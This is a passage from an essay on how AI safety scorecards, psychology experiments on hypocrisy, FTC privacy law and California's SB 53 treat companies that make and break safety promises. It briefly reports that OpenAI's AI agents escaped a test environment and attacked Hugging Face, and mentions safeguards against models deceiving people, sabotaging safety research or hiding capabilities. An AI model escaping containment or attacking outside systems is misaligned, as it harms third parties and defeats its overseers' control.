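A study in which every company has made the same promises can't show what happens to a company that promises more. It can only show how the raters treat promises once companies have made them, and here the raters give zero to both broken promises and undocumented ones.

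The raters also used only what companies published about themselves, and not press reports, leaks or outside analysis. If a newspaper had shown that a company was breaking a commitment, the company's score wouldn't have changed. Wang and colleagues defend the rule as fair because it gives companies control over their own scores.

Companies averaged only 17% on the commitment to protect model weights, compared with 53% overall, although they hadn't promised to publish details of their security. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

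The Future of Life Institute also found that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, so it left weight protection out and looked instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks from their models. A company that says nothing about protecting its weights therefore loses no points with the Institute but gets a zero from the other rater.

Signing was the only decision a company could make that affected N, and it carried a risk. Apple signed five months before the cutoff for evidence and came last with 13%, while xAI never signed and got no score. This is the clearest case so far of a company getting a bad score because it made a promise, but it happened because the study scored only companies that had signed. The raters could have scored xAI on the same 30 items to see whether it did any better.

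The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades openness regardless of what a company has promised. Stanford University (2025) reported that among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta, for example, hadn't released a technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first over the same period.

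Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the transparency index in 2025, and all four ranked in the bottom half. These rankings did not depend on anyone breaking a promise. A company drops on this kind of scorecard if it begins disclosing less, and it starts near the bottom if it has never disclosed much.

### Grading only the text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, grades only the text of twelve frameworks. The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (it could hardly be better). Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

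Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The study gives a lower score to a company that writes "we may consider" than to one that writes "we will". Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so the researchers could see this effect over time. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI might share certain documents with them, and it replaced "would" with "may" in many places. xAI lost marks on several criteria as a result.

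Google DeepMind lost marks in a similar way. It had written that it would update a model's safety case (its argument that the model is safe enough), but changed this to say that the case "may be updated if deemed necessary". Wording like this is one reason Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on this scorecard, 21% to 20%, even though Google DeepMind is well ahead on the AI Safety Index.

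So a company that reacts to scrutiny by making its promises vaguer will lose marks under this scoring, but it can break those promises without losing any. xAI scored 75%, the joint highest, for its commitment to keep the public informed about its risk assessments. The same researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The release had no effect on the score.

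This is close to the reverse of premise 2, since the company gains from making the promise and isn't penalized for breaking it. The researchers warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, and that their method may overrate companies that don't follow through.

But companies can also benefit from silence on this scorecard, because the study only includes those that published a framework. Six Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai, broke their promise to publish one and get no score, while Cohere kept its promise and gets a public 8%. Counting the six as zeros would have moved Cohere from last out of twelve to twelfth out of eighteen and lowered the median to about 13%.

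A company about to publish a thin framework might well notice that it could publish and come last, or break its promise and not appear in the results. The researchers had a sensible reason to leave out companies without frameworks, since they wanted to study existing ones. But anyone who reads the results as a ranking of companies will get the wrong idea about Cohere and Mistral.

### Who pays for silence

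| Scorecard | What the raters grade | A company with no commitment | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Frameworks, conduct and outcomes | Gets a D- or an F for frameworks, and a grade in every other domain | Whatever each reviewer decides |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping shared commitments | Gets no score | A zero on that item, the same as for missing evidence |
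| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The text of frameworks | Gets no score if it has no framework | Nothing |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure, against one list | Gets a score on the same list | Nothing beyond the marks for what it didn't disclose |

None of these four scorecards has a rule that scores a company lower for breaking a promise than for the same conduct without a promise. Silence helps a company only when it keeps the company from being scored. Two of the scorecards leave out companies that made no commitment or published no framework, so those companies can't get a poor score. The other two grade every company on their list, and the silent ones mostly do badly.

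The remaining possible source of a penalty is the discretion of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, who could mark companies down for making more commitments without any rule requiring it. The index's nine companies are too few to detect such a penalty. The companies that promise most also test their models more, publish more and do better on safety benchmarks, so you can't tell how they would have scored with the same conduct and fewer promises. Comparing scores over time has a similar problem, because the institute added indicators and a reviewer between editions while the companies were also changing.

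A real penalty could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the reviewers' annoyance about the weakened pledge took 0.2 points off Anthropic's overall score. Without that deduction, Anthropic would have scored 2.86 and received a B-, the only B of any kind in the table, instead of a C+. Anthropic still comes first with the C+, and the published results would not show the deduction, so only the reviewers would know about it.

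The institute could test this alongside the next edition by giving some reviewers a file on an invented company and others the same file plus a promise that the company later breaks. Any difference in the average grades would be the effect of the promise, because the files would otherwise be identical.

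## How people judge a broken promise compared with no promise

Psychologists have run similar experiments for years, mostly with students and online volunteers rather than AI experts. In a typical one, everyone reads about a person who does something wrong, and some also read that he had earlier spoken up for the value he violated. People usually judge the same act more harshly when it contradicts what the person said, and they often think worse of a hypocrite than of someone who never endorsed the value. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviews when this happens.

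That is close to premise 2, but it concerns people endorsing values rather than companies making promises. Other experiments have tested promises and companies more directly.

### Broken, kept and exceeded promises

Gneezy and Epley (2014), in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding*, tested how people react when someone breaks, keeps or exceeds a promise. Chicago Booth, Epley's business school, describes an experiment in which 60 undergraduates earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40. Nobody had time to finish alone, so each student got a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers had secretly told some partners to solve five, some ten and some fifteen.

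Students were happier when a partner kept a promise to solve ten puzzles than when the partner broke it, but they were no happier when the partner solved fifteen. They also thought that partners who solved fifteen had worked no harder than those who solved ten. Gneezy and Epley found the same pattern when people remembered real promises, and when they imagined getting better or worse concert seats than a ticket seller had promised.

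Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts participants' happiness on a scale from −5 to 5. Happiness was about −3 for broken promises, 4 for kept promises and 3 for exceeded promises. When participants thought back later, the ratings were about −2, 3 and 3.5, respectively.

If people judge companies this way, a company should promise less than it expects to deliver. Suppose a company is equally likely to complete six, ten or fourteen rounds of outside testing on its next model. The table applies the first set of ratings to three promises the company could make.

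| Promise | Manages 6 | Manages 10 | Manages 14 | Average reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 rounds | −3 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 14 rounds | −3 | −3 | 4 | −0.7 |

The company does the same amount of testing in every row, but the lowest promise gets the best reaction. This example assumes that narrow misses annoy people as much as wide ones, and that nobody gives the company credit for an ambitious promise. Policy scoring does give that credit, so it favors more ambitious promises.

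The results favor modest promises over ambitious ones, but they don't clearly favor making no promise. Gneezy and Epley's last experiment suggests that exceeding a promise earns so little extra credit because people put extra value on a kept promise. A company that promises six rounds and delivers six may get more credit than one that delivers six without promising any. But TIME reports that people in one of the experiments were happier when someone surpassed their expectations than when someone met them, so a company that promised nothing might benefit from pleasantly surprising people.

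The puzzle experiment also can't show how much of the unhappiness came from the broken promise. A student whose partner solved five puzzles instead of ten earned less money, and would probably have been disappointed even without a promise.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) come closer to separating the effect of a person's words from the effect of their conduct. They propose that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites send a false signal. If you condemn cheating, others will infer that you don't cheat and feel deceived if they find out that you do.

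The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a first study in which 619 online participants each read four stories, about doping on a track team, cheating on a chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project, and infidelity. A character who condemned the bad behavior seemed more trustworthy and likeable, but only if participants didn't know how the character behaved. In a second study, condemning the behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In a third, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of someone who downloaded it and falsely denied doing so.

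The fourth study matters most for premise 2. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet, but judged hypocrites who made no such admission more harshly. In the fifth study, participants still judged hypocrites harshly if they confessed only to an unrelated wrong of similar seriousness.

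A company that misses a commitment should therefore do better if it announces the failure itself than if a journalist finds out. It would have to admit to that specific failure, though, since being candid about some other problem probably wouldn't help.

But a promise is about future conduct, while condemning something, such as cheating, implies something about how the speaker behaves now. A company that promises to publish safety reports may fully intend to do it. On the false-signaling theory, people should be angriest at a company that never meant to keep its promise and more forgiving of one that tried and failed, but outsiders usually can't tell the two apart.

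O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, discuss the rival theory that people see hypocrisy when someone enjoys moral benefits he hasn't earned. On this view, a company that used its safety promises to recruit researchers and win over politicians might still seem hypocritical after admitting it broke them, because it would still have those benefits.

### When the hypocrite is a company

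Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, tested whether the order of a company's statements and behavior affects how hypocritical it seems. In one version of their experiment, the company made a statement about its social responsibility and then acted against it. In the other, the bad behavior came before the statement. Participants judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came first.

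A company that announces a safety policy only after something goes wrong may look less hypocritical than one that already had the policy and broke it. This is a problem for safety frameworks, which are useful mainly because companies publish them before the dangerous model exists.

Wagner and colleagues also found that how abstract a company's statement is affects how hypocritical the company looks. Almost any release is compatible with "We take safety seriously", but a release without a same-day report breaks the promise "we will publish a report on the day of release". Companies already have one reason to be vague, since outsiders catch fewer breaches of vague promises, and people's reactions to the breaches they do hear about may give companies another.

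*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (Lewin and Warren, 2024) reports six newer studies on companies, using an adapted version of Wagner and colleagues' hypocrisy scale. CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.

In the first study, 338 university students compared two situations involving an invented company called Nova. In both, a news organization reported that Nova was doing worse on its carbon footprint, human rights and community investment. In one, Nova had claimed to be improving, and in the other it had admitted to getting worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference, the students averaged 5.01 in favor of the company that admitted to getting worse. This is a moderate effect, a little under half a standard deviation from neutral. Many said they chose that company because it was honest or wasn't lying. But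 of the 86 who preferred the company that claimed to be improving, about half said that some sign of improvement was better than none.

This fits the finding about honest hypocrites, but neither version of Nova was silent. A company that publishes nothing about its safety testing hasn't admitted to anything, so it might not get the credit Nova got for honesty.

The second study had a much bigger effect but a weaker design. All 300 American participants read part of a sustainability report by Caterpillar, the construction equipment maker, and some also read that the company had spent over $16 million on lobbying, mainly to block climate action. Those who read about the lobbying rated Caterpillar's hypocrisy at 5.27 out of 7, compared with 3.03 for the others, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. But the comparison group read nothing bad about Caterpillar. A fairer test would have included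 a group that read about the lobbying but not the sustainability report.

The third study used Nova again and varied both its report and the news about the company. Among the 185 people in the analysis, those who got conflicting information rated Nova's hypocrisy at 4.34, compared with 3.81 for the rest. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Lewin and Warren also counted information as conflicting when Nova reported bad results and the news praised it, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of a company overstating its virtue. They say that conflicting information made people 43 times more likely to accuse Nova of hypocrisy in a social media post, but their regression coefficient of 2.00 implies that the odds were about seven times higher.

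Lewin and Warren also tested whether the reason for the contradiction matters. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, had distinguished companies that deceive people from companies that are merely inconsistent. Lewin and Warren found a backlash against both. People morally condemned companies for missing their targets as well as for having bad motives, so good intentions may protect a company less than the false-signaling theory suggests.

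In the last study, a contradiction did more damage to a company with high credibility than to one with low credibility. But the low-credibility company started with worse ratings, so a trusted company might fall from 8 out of 10 to 5 and still be ahead of a distrusted one that fell from 4 to 3. Something like this may have happened on the AI Safety Index, where reviewers were scathing about Anthropic's weakened pledge but still ranked the company first.

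Dong and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect for people. Participants judged competent hypocrites more severely than less competent ones, even when their competence was unrelated to the hypocrisy, because the gap between their words and deeds seemed more deliberate and more selfish. If this carries over to companies, people will be less likely to believe that a leading AI developer failed to publish a promised report by accident than that a less capable one did.

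Given these results, it is understandable that some firms hide environmental certifications they have earned for fear of looking hypocritical. But people also penalize hedging. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. Some speakers took a flexible stance, such as "It is sometimes okay to lie", and behaved accordingly. Participants penalized them more than hypocrites who said that lying was never acceptable and lied anyway.

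By analogy, a company that promises to publish safety reports "where appropriate" could look worse than one that promises to always publish them and sometimes doesn't. I expect the effect to be weaker here, because many people see honesty as a nearly absolute rule and few see publishing model cards that way.

### The Copenhagen interpretation of ethics

A well-known blog essay describes another way that promising could attract blame. According to the essay, people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem for not doing more, even if their involvement helped slightly, but don't blame those who ignored it. The essay considers this a mistake and calls it the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", after the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes its state.

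This is broader than the dislike of hypocrites, because it doesn't require a broken promise. A company could publish a safety framework, follow it fully, and still get more criticism than a company with no framework, because it had taken on the problem and visibly hadn't solved it.

The experiments mostly count against a general rule that involvement alone attracts blame. The blame seems to come from a gap between words and conduct. If involvement were enough, honest hypocrites should have been judged more harshly than people who did the same thing in silence, since they had raised the issue and then failed to live up to it. Participants judged the two about equally. People also reacted warmly to kept promises, and they thought better of characters who condemned wrongdoing as long as nothing contradicted them.

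However, none of these experiments tested the central case, in which one person does a little good and another does nothing. Participants might well have judged the first person more harshly for not doing more.

Akash Wasil said this was happening to Anthropic in a 2023 online discussion, when the company had published its safety framework and OpenAI hadn't yet released one. He wrote that Anthropic was getting "a disproportionate amount of criticism because they're the ones who spoke up", and that other developers had no such policies at all. The complaint in that exchange was that Anthropic's commitments were too loose, which can't be said of a company that has made none. Nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment.

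Wasil is one observer, and he didn't count criticisms or compare companies that behaved alike. He was also one of the critics. In the same comment, he said people had described the framework as setting out concrete conditions for a pause, and that he found this description misleading after reading the framework. He was objecting to a gap between how people advertised the policy and what it said, so some of the criticism fits the false-signaling theory just as well.

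### Is the extra blame fair?

If people blame a company that breaks a promise more than one that made no promise and behaved just as badly, they may be right to, because other people act on promises. An engineer might take a job at a company because it promised to test its models, and a government might put off a law because companies had promised to do what the law would require. The White House commitments, which companies meant to last until regulation replaced them, gave officials some reason to wait. A company that breaks a promise to test its models has released a poorly tested model, as its silent competitor has, and has also let down everyone who relied on its word.

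People also seem more reluctant to let someone down when they have made a promise. *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* reports experimental evidence for three separate reasons why people keep their word. They feel bound by a promise even if the other person doesn't expect them to keep it. They dislike disappointing people's expectations, whether or not a promise created them. And they especially dislike disappointing expectations that their own promise created.

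Promises would also be less useful if there were no penalty for breaking them. Stone and Stremitzer discuss the prediction that people will rely too little on a promise if they think whoever made it is likely to have a selfish reason to break it. AI companies often have such a reason, because a competitor may be about to release a better model. If nobody minded when they broke promises, outsiders would have little reason to believe the next one, and a careful company would lose a way to show that it was careful. Piovarchy, writing about people who blame others for what they do themselves, likewise argues that we have a strong interest in keeping track of who has which commitments.

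The reliance argument is weaker for vague promises, since hardly anyone can plan around a commitment to "advance privacy". It is also weaker when a company announces well in advance that it is dropping a promise, because people then have time to adjust and the harm is smaller than if they learn about it after a release.

Whether a broken promise should lower a company's grade also depends on what the grade measures. If two companies skipped the same tests on equally dangerous models, but only one had promised to run them, they should get the same grade for safety because the danger to the public is the same, though their grades for trustworthiness could reasonably differ. A scorecard that combines the two in one number will give the company that broke its promise a lower score, and readers may wrongly conclude that its model is more dangerous. Even if the reliance argument justifies the extra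 blame, a fair penalty can still discourage companies from making promises.

### Do experts react the same way?

The experiments are weak evidence of whether expert reviewers would apply a penalty, or how large it would be. Participants typically read a short story and rated how much they liked someone or how hypocritical a company seemed, whereas the AI Safety Index's reviewers grade whole companies from a file of evidence. An effect of a third of a standard deviation on a hypocrisy scale can't be converted into a change in a grade for risk assessment.

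Experts might be less prone than the public to blame a company more for breaking a promise than for never making one. They see which companies have said nothing about safety and which have given details, while a newspaper reader may never hear that a safety report is missing if nobody promised it. They also know that keeping an ambitious commitment is harder than keeping a vague one.

The reviewers could equally be more prone to it. Some of them have spent years arguing for these commitments or building their own work on them, so they relied on the promises more than most people did and have more reason to feel let down. Demasi and Voegtlin (2022) found that people's reactions to inconsistent information about a company's social responsibility depend partly on personality traits, including extraversion and neuroticism. With only seven reviewers, a scorecard's treatment of broken promises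 could depend on who is on the panel.

The experiments apply better to people who read scorecards than to people who write them. Lewin and Warren linked perceived hypocrisy to boycotting a company, selling its shares and being less interested in working there. An AI company that competes for a small number of researchers may worry about the effect on hiring even if its grade doesn't change.

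## When the law holds AI companies to their own promises

A company that breaks a promise can lose money as well as goodwill if a regulator can sue over it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought such cases over online privacy since the late 1990s. The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2014) describe the results in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*.

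### Suing over a privacy policy

The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Suppose an online shop says in its privacy policy that it will never sell customers' email addresses, and then sells them. The sale might be legal on its own, but the policy misled customers who believed it, so the FTC can bring a deception case. If a rival shop sold addresses without promising not to, the FTC would find it much harder to show deception.

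Deception law therefore has the same gap as adherence scoring, and vague wording protects companies under both. A shop whose policy says it "may share information with selected partners" can sell its customers' addresses without contradicting that policy.

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy work does more than enforce companies' promises, although they say it is commonly seen as thin and limited to that. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements rather than court rulings, but companies study the settlements to work out what the FTC will accept, so the settlements work much like judge-made law. In their view, the FTC used them to develop more specific standards over time and to set some baselines. They also discuss moving from "broken promises" to "broken expectations", which would make it harder for a company to avoid liability through careful drafting.

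The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if a company never promised to avoid them. Tushnet (2016), summarizing a book by the legal scholar Chris Jay Hoofnagle, writes that the FTC first used its deception power to push companies towards better privacy policies, then increasingly used its unfairness power. In scorecard terms, the FTC started with adherence scoring and added a common standard.

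Companies still didn't promise much. *Understanding Privacy Policies*, a study from New York University's law school, found that the average policy complied with 39% of the guidelines that the FTC issued in 2012. Terms that would cost companies money or constrain their behavior were less likely to appear. That could be because companies were avoiding promises that the FTC could enforce, or because they just disliked burdensome obligations.

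The study also found big differences between markets. Adult sites explained their practices most clearly and reported collecting and sharing less data than other sites, while cloud computing firms wrote more about data security. Customers in those markets probably care more about privacy or security, so a company may risk being sued over a promise if making it wins business.

### What California's SB 53 requires

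A company can avoid the risk of a deception claim by promising nothing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, takes that option away from the largest AI developers. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model has to publish some basic information when it releases the model, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

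A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident also has to involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

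The framework has to cover ten topics. It must explain how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before a release, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, makes sure staff follow the framework, and manages risks from models it uses internally. Finally, it must say how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, and when it will update the framework.

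SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on each new model no later than its release. The report must summarize the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. This rule would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Google's promises had no deadline. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have struggled to argue that opening a model to all its free users was mainly an evaluation.

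The company has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and requires no notice before the change, so a company can lower a promise as long as it publicly explains why afterwards.

A company violates the law if it fails to publish a framework or fails to follow the one it has. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

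SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. Late amendments added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely tries to follow its framework and fails has still violated the law, although a court might set a lower penalty.

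This gives a company a reason to be careful about what it puts in the framework. A good-faith exception for failed attempts would make ambitious promises less risky but would also make the law harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove that a company hadn't really tried.

### Why a company can't stay silent but can promise little

Suppose a large developer doesn't want outsiders to test its models. SB 53 requires it to publish a framework covering ten topics, including outside testing, but the law only requires it to describe its approach. The developer could write that it decides case by case whether outside testing would be useful, and then never find it useful. A court might eventually rule that this sentence doesn't describe an approach, but the law sets no minimum amount of testing.

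If a developer promises that outside experts will test every major model for two weeks before release, but one launch runs late and they get only a week, the developer has failed to follow its framework and could owe up to $1 million. A less ambitious developer that made no such promise has probably complied, even if it let no outsiders test anything.

The table compares three companies that each release a model without outside testing. The last row shows a hypothetical law that requires outside testing of every model.

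| | Says nothing about outside testing | Says it decides case by case | Promises to test every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Probably no violation | Probably no violation | Possible violation |
| SB 53 | Violation, because the topic is missing | Probably no violation | Violation |
| Law that requires outside testing | Violation | Violation | Violation |

SB 53 changes the result only for the company that says nothing. A company that replaces a vague promise with a specific one still increases its legal risk, as it does under deception law. Only the hypothetical law, which works like common-standard scoring, removes this disadvantage.

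The two invented companies from earlier can be used to estimate the risk roughly. Company A made 40 specific promises and could expect 3.2 recorded breaches, while company B made five vague ones and could expect 0.4. If all the promises were in frameworks covered by SB 53, and the state won the maximum penalty for every recorded breach, A would expect to pay $3.2 million and B $0.4 million, even though B breaks its promises at four times A's rate.

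These amounts are small for companies of this size, and actual penalties would probably be lower, since the state won't sue over every violation. A company may worry more about news reports that it broke the law.

The law could also make B's breaches easier to find, because it lets employees responsible for managing the most serious risks report violations to the Attorney General and bars companies from punishing them for it. These employees might know that a company ignored its framework even when no public information suggests it. If their reports raised B's detection rate from 20% to 80%, B would have 1.6 expected recorded breaches instead of 0.4. But this helps less when a promise is very vague, because employees can only report a breach if the framework is clear enough to break.

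A thin framework also has non-legal drawbacks for a company. It gets low marks in policy scoring, and critics can compare it with a competitor's framework on the same ten topics. SB 53 makes weak promises more visible, though it doesn't make them illegal, because critics previously had nothing to compare if a company published no framework.

### Do other laws set a minimum?

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to cover certain topics in their own framework but mostly lets them decide how much protection is enough. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the act as building on the California law.

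The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A template framework from METR (2025), based mainly on that chapter, shows how much more structure this involves. It has separate parts for identifying a risk, analyzing it, deciding whether it is acceptable, and checking whether the safeguards work.

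The code therefore sets a minimum for which risks a company considers and how it considers them. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could follow the same steps and reach very different standards of safety.

Illinois has taken another route with SB 315, a 2026 law that KTVU reports is the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Auditors can catch a company breaking a promise that outsiders wouldn't otherwise know it had broken, though they can't make a weak promise stronger.

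Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". A stricter legal minimum would bind OpenAI's competitors, which its own promises can't do, though a company under this much scrutiny also has obvious reasons to look cooperative.

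### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the two best-known complaints under SB 53. Both are about OpenAI, which disputes the allegations.

The first came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had triggered the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this required special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

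OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI wrote there that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it said the safeguards weren't required.

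If OpenAI's reading is right, it kept its promise. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI released a model without the safeguards it had promised, and its "clarification" was a revision that weakened the promise, announced just when the safeguards were due. The difference matters under SB 53, which requires a company to justify a material change but not an explanation of what it meant all along. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its model had long-range autonomy. The promise's ambiguous wording gave OpenAI room to defend itself that clear wording would not have.

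The second complaint, in September, is less about wording. In May, OpenAI had published a new document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model on the same four risks as the EU code. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards.

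The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini report that the models' safety documents don't mention the tiers and have no sections for the four risks.

OpenAI told them it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It described the framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. This suggests that OpenAI thinks the tests it published are enough.

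That defense seems reasonable for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a clear rating under a different name. It is weaker for loss of control, since the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments a company carries out under its framework. Keeping the results private could therefore be a violation too. Based on what OpenAI has published, the September complaint looks stronger than the February one, but a court might still accept that the other tests fulfilled the promise.

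Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that the companies choose their own rules and the law then requires them to follow them. The September complaint shows the risk of choosing more rules. If OpenAI's document had promised to "consider" loss of control instead of assigning it a tier, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for its complaint.

### What California has done since

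On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit claims public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law. The suit therefore doesn't settle either of the Midas Project's complaints.

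The first claim partly resembles an FTC deception case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If OpenAI had said nothing about its test environments, the state couldn't accuse it of misleading people about them.

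The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise in the same way. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, and it could make the same claim against a company that had promised nothing. Like the FTC with its two powers, California can challenge both OpenAI's conduct and the gap between that conduct and the company's words.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responds that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also points out that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. The state says OpenAI has been far from open and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

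The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. It is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, and for OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question. These demands could matter far more than the fines.

### Separate documents for legal duties

Like OpenAI, Anthropic puts its legal duties in a separate document. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that the company has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains separate, and a February 2026 rewrite of that policy added a roadmap of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

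One view is that this separation lets companies keep ambitious goals. If every sentence in a company's safety policy could lead to a $1 million penalty, its lawyers would want to remove any goal that the company might miss. With two documents, the company can promise what it is sure it can do in one and describe what it hopes to do in the other. Outsiders can still criticize it for falling short of its hopes.

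The other view is that a separate legal framework shrinks what the state can enforce. SB 53 says that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, and the law was supposed to make such frameworks binding. If a company writes a second, narrower document and calls that its legal framework, the promises in the first become voluntary again. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and those may be the practices outsiders most want enforced.

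A voluntary policy may not be completely separate from the framework that SB 53 regulates. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the document is called. The state could argue that a detailed voluntary policy meets this definition, though no court has decided this. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. A company could therefore owe a penalty if it claims in a voluntary policy to have a safeguard that it knows it doesn't have. But the good-faith exception should protect a company that honestly aims to put a safeguard in place and fails.

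That seems like a sensible way to treat real aims, and it makes the first view fairly convincing for goals a company doesn't yet know how to reach. The view is much less convincing for things the company already does. For example, Anthropic commits to keep its current protections against theft of its model weights whatever its competitors do. If a commitment like that appeared only in a voluntary document, separation would weaken enforcement without protecting any ambitious goal, because the company already knows it can keep the promise.

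OpenAI's documents don't fit either view neatly. If the Midas Project is right about the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, only the legal document covers loss of control. In that case, the law got OpenAI to make a promise it hadn't made voluntarily, and the Midas Project now accuses the company of breaking it.

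## Greenhushing: why companies with climate targets keep quiet

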